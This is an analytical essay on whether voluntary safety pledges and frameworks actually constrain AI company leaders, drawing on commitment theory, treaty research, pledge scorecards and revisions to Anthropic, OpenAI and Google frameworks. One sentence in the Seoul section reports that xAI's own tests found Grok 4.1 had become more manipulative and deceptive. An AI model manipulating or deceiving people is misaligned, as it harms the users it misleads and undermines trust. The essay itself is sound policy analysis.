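# Do voluntary safety commitments constrain the leaders of AI companies? The evidence, and the test of OpenAI's capped-profit structure

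## What would it take for a voluntary safety commitment to bind a company's leaders?

A voluntary safety commitment is a promise about safety that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer makes without being required to by law. A well-known example is the Charter OpenAI published in 2018, which sets out principles for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Competitors such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also made safety promises. The executives who make these promises also decide when to train and release new models, and their companies usually earn more and raise money more easily by releasing sooner.

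A voluntary safety commitment binds a company's leaders if it makes them act against their own immediate preference or interest. Many promises are never tested this way. A company can promise to do what it already planned to do, then fully keep that promise without giving anything up.

### Five kinds of commitment

A public pledge is a statement to a government or the public. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups these commitments under three duties: make products safe before release, secure the models, and earn public trust. The version that the first seven companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, so it excluded every model already on the market.

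A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the core of these documents as "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model reaches a certain capability threshold, a specified response follows. Under Microsoft's framework, for instance, a model rated "high" or "critical" risk needs further review and safeguards, while one rated "low" or "medium" can go ahead under the company's ordinary rules.

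Other promises concern a company's purpose and who controls it. A developer may write a mission into its founding documents, or give power over the business to people with no financial stake in it. Anthropic promises in its certificate of incorporation to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", and a separate trust has a role in its governance.

A developer can also limit what its investors may earn, which weakens the incentive to pursue profit. OpenAI did this from 2019 to 2025 with a profit cap, which limited returns to a multiple of each investment and assigned any excess to its nonprofit parent.

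Finally, a company can set up an internal team and promise it resources. OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

### How a promise can tie someone's hands

The theory of commitment grew out of the economics of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a person can gain by giving up freedom of choice, provided the sacrifice is irreversible and the other side can see it. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher achieves little, since the seller knows he would. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in total. He would now rather walk away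 than pay it, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

Schelling also noted that the seller can try to undo the commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. In his account, most contractual commitments only move the negotiation to someone else, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or less willing to give way. A company that makes a promise only to itself lacks even that protection, because whoever made the promise can also cancel it.

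The house buyer limits his own choices to gain an advantage over the seller, whereas a safety promise is meant to reassure people. Schelling treated such promises separately, as something the parties need whenever an agreement leaves one of them a reason to cheat. His example was the corporation's "right" to be sued. No company wants to be sued, but one that couldn't be would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because others would have little reason to trust its promises.

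Without such a penalty, a promise is what economists call cheap talk: a statement that does not directly affect anyone's payoff. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a firm, Rayco, that must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. In their first case, Sally does best in the job that suits her. If her ability is high, she gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. She has no reason to lie, so Rayco can ask her. Then they change one number, so that a low-ability Sally also gets 2 from the demanding job (perhaps because it pays better). Now she claims high ability whatever her ability is, and Rayco learns nothing by asking.

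AI developers look more like the second Sally. Whether or not a company would hold back a dangerous model, it wants regulators, customers and job applicants to think it would. Its statement that it would may well be sincere, but a listener cannot tell from the statement alone. According to Farrell and Rabin, cheap talk can still carry rough information when the two sides' interests partly overlap. They overlap somewhat here, since a disaster would hurt the developer too.

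A costly signal solves this problem because an insincere sender would be unwilling to bear its cost. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished sinking costs, where a leader incurs the cost up front (by mobilizing troops, for example), from tying hands, where the leader incurs it later and only if he backs down. In an October 2023 brief for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, applied these ideas to AI. They counted a public commitment to test models as tying hands and a large investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost. They added installment costs, which fall due over time, as with continuing verification of AI systems, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs early but can later recoup, as with investment in more interpretable models. On this scheme, a public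 pledge is a costly signal only if somebody will penalize the company for breaking it.

Reiter (2025), however, argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that national leaders avoid the binding commitments Schelling describes. They keep a way out because a binding commitment could drag them into the wrong war. Reiter's evidence comes mainly from the Cold War and applies only loosely to companies. Still, an executive who believes that falling behind a less careful rival would be a disaster has much the same motive, so we should probably expect most safety promises to include a way out.

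### Four questions to ask of any promise

This literature suggests four questions: is the promise precise enough to be broken, who can check it, who can change it, and who can punish a breach?

Schelling advised making commitments precise, to leave as little room as possible for judgment when the time comes to fulfil them. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan, announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not set baseline amounts, so nobody could have worked out afterwards whether it had raised or cut a country's aid. A developer that promises "substantial" resources for safety, with no baseline, creates the same problem. But precision also has drawbacks. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that specific rules are easier to enforce but date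 quickly and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. The paper is about regulators, but a company drafting its own rules faces the same trade-off and has an added reason to be vague, because vagueness protects it.

A commitment is hard to check when it depends on something outsiders can't observe. Schelling proposed tying the bargain to something observable, as when an employer pays a salesman for sales because it cannot measure effort. Outsiders can see whether an AI company published a test report, but rarely how hard the testers tried or what the chief executive said when the results came in.

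The power to change a promise matters as much as its wording. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, reproduces Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In a later version, Anthropic promises delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic described the revision as a move to more realistic unilateral commitments, and a company may have good reasons to revise a policy that it wrote when it knew less. But a promise that a company can rewrite alone is close to a forecast of its own behaviour. The main restraint is the embarrassment of being seen to rewrite it, and Schelling expected people backing away from a commitment to look for an excuse, preferably "a rationalized reinterpretation of the original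 commitment".

Punishment can come from a court awarding damages, staff resigning, customers leaving, or a board dismissing the chief executive. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard three-part definition of accountability: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. Publishing more documents helps only with observation. King and Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, the US chemical manufacturers' self-regulation programme, and concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

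### Compliance and constraint

A company may pass all four tests and keep its promise without having given up anything. Political scientists encountered this problem when studying treaties, which researchers had found that states mostly comply with, even with little enforcement. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) illustrates it with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a better-funded one, finds about the same number, and concludes that the cuts did no harm. She has not noticed that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

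States can choose treaties that they will find easy to keep. Downs and colleagues therefore proposed measuring a treaty's depth, or how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. They modelled two countries with 100% tariffs that agree to cut them and punish cheating by suspending the deal. In their model, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to support a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even the threat of permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. A good record of keeping shallow promises without enforcement is therefore weak evidence that deep ones would be kept.

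This can mislead someone scoring AI companies. In an invented example, two firms, Alder and Birch, make the same five promises: to describe each new model publicly, to reward people who report security flaws, to label AI-generated images, to fund university research, and to give outside testers eight weeks with every model before release. Both firms had already been doing the first four for years. A year later, each has kept four of the five promises and scores 80%.

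Alder kept its four promises, which were all things it already did. When a rival launched a competing product, Alder's chief executive gave the testers one week and then released the model. Birch carelessly failed to publish one model description, but it kept its testing promise. Its chief executive had argued in writing for immediate release but found no way around the promise, so he or she waited the eight weeks and the company lost $40 million in sales. We can measure how much the promises constrained each firm by adding up what it gave up to keep them, compared with what it would have done had it never promised. The total is zero for Alder and $40 million for Birch.

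The memo matters in that example because, if Birch's chief executive had wanted to wait anyway, the sum would be zero for Birch too, and an outsider would see the same behaviour. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) shows how much this can matter. Countries that sign Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty agree not to restrict current-account payments, such as those for imports. In yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in 350 of 1,354 observations (26%) and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746 (76%). But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. After adjusting for unobserved differences between the groups, von Stein concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own and that the treaty mostly screened for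 countries that were ready to comply.

*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) disputed both the statistics and the inference in von Stein's re-examination of Simmons's earlier work. It argued, rightly it seems, that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. The same holds for companies. Cautious founders may be more likely to make safety promises, and those promises may still stop them, years later, from doing something they have come to want.

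There are too few AI companies to run regressions like von Stein's. It is more useful to look at individual companies and ask what their leaders wanted before the promise conflicted with it, whether they acted differently after making the promise, and what they did when keeping it hurt the business. This approach will still miss some cases. If managers schedule eight weeks of testing from the start, for example, the promise may bind them without causing any recorded dispute.

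### The law behind corporate promises

Whether anyone outside management can block a change or punish a breach often depends on the company's legal form. Four concepts matter here.

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit, or for a set purpose. Directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders, and directors of a charity owe it to the charity's mission. OpenAI's Charter contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but humanity holds no shares and cannot sue, so the sentence alone gives nobody a legal claim.

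Under nonprofit control, the power to choose who runs a business belongs to a nonprofit, which has no owners and may not pay out profits to insiders. The people who can formally punish a breach therefore do not profit from it. Whether this constrains the company's leaders depends on whether the nonprofit's directors can use their power against executives, investors and staff who want something else.

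A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This duty is loose, and in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce it.

A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, supervises charities on the public's behalf because a charity has no shareholders to supervise it. The attorney general can investigate a charity, sue its directors, and object when it gives up assets or control. OpenAI's nonprofit answers to the attorneys general of Delaware and of California, where it operates.

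Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and reaches a bleak verdict: whatever the structure, the companies resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. Testing that claim takes cases where the two pulled apart, and OpenAI's history has several:

- **2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory.
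- **2019:** OpenAI creates a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control in order to raise money from investors.
- **2023:** The nonprofit's board dismisses Altman as chief executive in November, and he returns within a week.
- **2025:** OpenAI replaces capped profit shares with ordinary stock in a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit becomes the OpenAI Foundation.
- **2026:** Lawsuits put OpenAI's promises before the courts.

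## Do AI companies keep their published pledges?

Public pledges are the easiest safety commitments to check, because anyone can compare them with what the company later did in public. AI companies have mostly kept the parts of their pledges they could meet by publishing a document or joining a group. They have been less consistent about keeping the parts that would have taken up time before a release.

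### The White House commitments

The most thorough check of the 2023 White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and to Apple, which signed in July 2024. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024.

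One indicator comes from the seventh commitment, in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". To earn the point, a company had to name such a team publicly, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers scored every company separately, and all four on the paper discussed any disagreement. Google and Inflection passed because their documents described safety assessments before launch and teams with the power to block malicious users. The other 14 companies failed, including OpenAI and Amazon. Amazon described training its employees on fairness and privacy but gave no evidence that it had empowered a team.

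The average score across all 30 indicators was 52% or 53%, depending on the version of the paper. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 points (13%). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang's team suspects that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Von Stein found a similar pattern with the IMF treaty, whose signatories had mostly changed their practices before signing.

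Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in one place and full marks in another.)

These low scores are weak evidence that companies neglected security. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its weights well and reasonably say little about it, because a description might help an attacker. The scores do show that outsiders had no way to check the companies' security.

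The method can also be too generous. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US government. All 16 earned another for describing what their models can do, which they would do anyway to sell the models. Anthropic received all four points for watermarking images and audio because it made no models that produce either. Without those four indicators, the average across companies falls from 53% to about 47%. Many of the scores were also hard to judge. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 (76%), and Wang's team blames much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

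OpenAI ranked first because it had published evidence of meeting more of the commitments than any other company. That is little evidence of whether the commitments changed what OpenAI did. It received full marks for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find dangerous behaviour. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, citing the Washington Post, described OpenAI as rushing through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI could have rushed its testing and still received full marks, because the score did not depend on how long the testing took.

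The pledge on bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, had a similar weakness. In July 2024 the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Wang's team, using evidence from up to five months later, gave OpenAI full marks on this pledge. OpenAI may have widened the programme in between, but Stein-Perlman also thought the pledge was so loosely worded that a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies".

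Wang's team recommends that companies report what they did about each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed their behavior. Nobody collected that information for the White House commitments.

### Access for government testers

A promise to let a government test a model before release may burden a company more, since it may have to hold back a finished product during testing. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, announced in November 2023 that governments and leading AI companies had agreed to work together on such testing. By April 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access before release, according to a Politico report that the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* summarized. Only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had given the institute access.

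Anthropic had by then released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model available to the public. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. People at other developers mentioned the risk of leaking trade secrets and slowing releases. For its article *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly asked the UK government whether voluntary commitments were enough, given these problems. The government replied that the newer agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

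It is unclear whether the three companies broke a promise. Readers of the newsletter who looked for the text of the agreement found only Sunak's speech and a government press release, and without a written text it is hard to show that the companies broke it. One reader concluded that there was probably a verbal agreement and that the companies had violated its spirit, while another suspected that the agreement covered only a session at the summit. The companies did not deny having agreed to something in the comments that Politico published.

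Practice has improved since then. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that allowed the US AI Safety Institute to test their models, the only two of the 16 White House signatories to do so. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades the leading developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index lists the UK institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) as a tester of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 before release, and both the UK institute and its US counterpart as testers of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It lists only private testers for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Google DeepMind was the one company that gave access in 2024.

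This access may not have delayed anything. OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access any outside tester had was between two and three weeks, and that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. A developer that can already use its new model internally loses less by waiting to release it. If a model is dangerous when its own developer uses it, testing that ends after internal use begins comes too late to prevent that harm.

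### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported at the time. They also promised to disclose their models' capabilities and limitations, and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks.

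Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 became the best-known test of these promises. Google said the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins" but published no model card, the document describing how a developer built and tested a model. Three weeks later it released a six-page card, which one governance specialist called "meager", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google took more than a month to publish detailed information on safety tests, TIME found. A revised card of 28 April mentioned outside testers without naming them.

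That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI, the campaign group that organized the letter, said in a background document that the late report violated the spirit of the Seoul commitments and that Google's silence about government testing violated them outright. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul.

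PauseAI seems right to treat the two complaints differently. The Seoul text sets no deadline for a model report, and it lets companies withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Google could therefore defend the delay, though safety evidence is much less useful when it is published after the public has the model.

Google's silence about outside testing is harder to defend, because companies had promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders were involved, and Google could have kept that promise by answering "not at all". When reporters asked whether it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to US or UK government testers, Google did not say, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Months later, Google said it had shared the model with the UK institute only after its release.

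More than two years after the summit, two signatories, France's Mistral and China's Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), had still not kept the central promise to publish a safety framework. xAI has published one, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no procedure in it that connects crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release. xAI's report on Grok 4.1 does not specify any outside testing before release, even though xAI's own tests showed that the model had become more manipulative and deceptive. xAI answered earlier surveys from the institute but not the 2026 one.

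### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows these grades alongside the White House scores and the record on Seoul frameworks and outside testing.

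| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Index grade, July 2026 (points out of 4.3) | Framework promised at Seoul | Outside testers before release of the main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | Published | UK government |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | Published | UK and US governments, private testers |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C (2.01) | Published | Private testers |
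| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | Published | Private testers |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D− (0.88) | Not published | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D− (0.87) | Did not sign | None reported |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) | Published | None reported |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F (0.47) | Did not sign | None reported |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F (0.33) | Not published | None reported |

The same companies lead on both measures, but the index gives much lower marks. Wang's team gave a point for any documented step that met a minimum standard, while the institute's experts judged whether a company's practices were good enough for the risks. Meta could therefore earn two thirds of the available points from Wang's team and a D+ from the institute's experts.

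The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to specified danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. These changes are better evidence than the grades of whether promises bind, because a unilateral pause is about the biggest sacrifice an AI company can promise, and the four companies loosened that promise as their models became more capable. All four had also banned military uses of their models, but they gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence work.

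In early 2026, however, Anthropic kept one of its limits and lost a contract as a result. It had refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The White House scores cannot measure such a loss. It is unclear whether a prior commitment forced the decision, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may have wanted to refuse anyway.

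The institute is not a neutral grader. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said on publication that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". The indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Mistral objected that the approach penalizes companies that release their model weights, because customers can add the safety controls they need. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say about themselves.

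This is a reason to give the letter grades somewhat less weight, especially for existential safety, where no company scored above D+ and the result depends heavily on how dangerous the reviewers believe advanced AI to be. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the documents.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) says in its summary of the index that it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and he took the growing number of replies as a sign that the companies care. But filling in a survey takes little effort, and he gave no example of a company that delayed or changed a release because of its grade.

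### A comparison with the chemical industry

Nearly every leading Western developer has signed safety pledges, so there is no good comparison group to show how they would have acted without the pledges. The US chemical industry offered researchers a better test.

The industry's trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in 1989. Accidents such as the Union Carbide leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, had damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. All members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for cutting pollution. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The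 association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of the study.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions reports that factories file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, so that they could account for differences in emissions due to these factors. Then they measured how each firm's emissions changed from year to year, both in total and relative to these predictions.

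Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, though that test could detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period. These results don't establish that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, but King and Lenox found no evidence that it made them improve faster.

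Over the same years, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Someone who looked only at members would probably have seen cleaner factories and credited the programme. Lenox later attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). Similarly, if AI companies test their models more thoroughly now than in 2023, their pledges could be the reason, but so could customers, lawsuits, or more dangerous models.

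King and Lenox also warn that a shared code can work as a "smoke screen". Companies that would otherwise have responded to criticism in different ways all point to the same membership, so their responses no longer help outsiders tell which of them are careful. The Seoul commitments carry this risk, since Anthropic and Mistral can both say they signed.

The comparison is less close in other respects. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and small groups cooperate more easily, according to theories of collective action. The US nuclear power industry, which also had few companies, appears to have regulated itself successfully. But nuclear operators faced little economic competition, and their industry body could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its own assessments, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. AI companies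 compete fiercely, and there was no regulator to enforce the White House or Seoul commitments.

By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report said his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme. This is some reason to hope that outside scorecards can strengthen AI pledges too. However, King and Lenox had ten years of emissions figures that companies were legally required to report, whereas people who grade AI companies still depend largely on what those companies choose to publish.

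## Do safety frameworks hold when they would delay a release?

A safety framework is more demanding than most public pledges because the company states in advance what would make it hold a model back. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. All three have since rewritten theirs, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves more room to go ahead when rivals are less careful. Both companies slowed down at times in 2026, but it is hard to find a case where a framework forced a delay that the company's leaders did not want.

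### How a framework works

A safety framework specifies a capability threshold, a test, a required safeguard, a decision-maker and a rule for amendment. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has a threshold for AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's staff test models for this ability. If a model has it, the company promises safeguards that include classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), controls on which users can bypass them, and protection against theft of the model's weights. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to go ahead. The board must approve changes to the policy.

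Some thresholds are much harder to test, such as the one for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats it as crossed if its models' overall capabilities start improving twice as fast as before and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, for a ninefold combined gain, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if progress stays at its usual pace only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

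That November, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to AI, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities as a whole and uses progress before AI contributed much as the baseline, so METR's estimate doesn't establish whether the company has crossed it. But the two measures are close enough that it matters a great deal who judges whether the threshold has been crossed. If it has, several of Anthropic's promises about delay would apply.

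### Who decides, and what happens if a rival goes first

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In May 2026 OpenAI said this framework was still the foundation of its approach. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets capability levels that call for extra protection. The table compares how the three companies make decisions.

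| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | An internal body, which must approve a documented safety case before broad release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can change the text | Company leadership, advised by the same safety group and overseen by the board | Google, which has published four versions since May 2024 | The board, after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
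| If a rival releases a dangerous system first | OpenAI may lower its requirements, under conditions | Google notes that its security measures pay off fully only if the industry adopts them | Anthropic may go ahead, but must explain itself and get extra approval |

None of the three frameworks requires an outside body to approve a release. A review in the Frontier Risk newsletter, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called Google's new governance section thin and criticized its reliance on internal judgment.

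OpenAI's clause on rivals, which drew the most attention when it appeared in April 2025, says OpenAI may "adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the rival. These are serious conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and being more protective than a careless company may be a low standard.

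Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its competitors do. If it develops a model that crosses its AI research threshold and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon do the same, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make a strong case that they have contained that risk, it promises to match their level of protection and to delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it promises a significant effort to keep up, but not necessarily a delay.

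These promises do not cover the case that worries Anthropic most, in which a close rival has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". The promise to delay while in the lead may also not apply often. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic makes this route harder than an ordinary release. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. It must also publish its reasoning about competitors and describe what it did to warn the public. An executive who wanted to use a rival as an excuse would therefore have to persuade more people, partly in public.

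### How the promises changed

Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025, OpenAI had promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". OpenAI used to rate a model's risk after safeguards, but now rates its capability first and then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. This change is smaller than it sounds, because a very capable model with good enough safeguards could have passed under either rule.

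OpenAI did weaken the fixed limit on how much risk may remain. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it described the revision as setting stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on GreaterWrong, welcomed the clearer structure and the new attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it noted that the safeguards sections mostly do not specify how much assurance OpenAI needs, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

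Google's latest revision, version 3.1, went partly the other way by raising the security standard for models that people could misuse. It added measures against insiders and well-funded groups outside government.

Anthropic made the largest change. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a list of plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Most of the measures it once promised to take alone, or else pause, are now on the industry list.

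Under the new version, Anthropic also has to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, although it describes these goals as "not hard commitments". In April 2026 it gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the unredacted reports. Now Anthropic has to show them to only 200 employees, and the rest receive a lightly redacted version.

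Anthropic and OpenAI have also written separate documents for legal compliance. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article on the findings of the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes Anthropic's document as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI published its compliance document in May 2026 and kept the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework.

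### Why the companies wanted more room

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

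Roger Dearnaley put rough numbers on this in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose a company's leaders believe that advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if they develop it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. The argument is valid, but it depends on leaders correctly judging that they are more careful than their rivals. If the leaders of three companies each believe this about themselves, all three will keep developing it, even if they all think that slowing down together would raise the chance to 90%.

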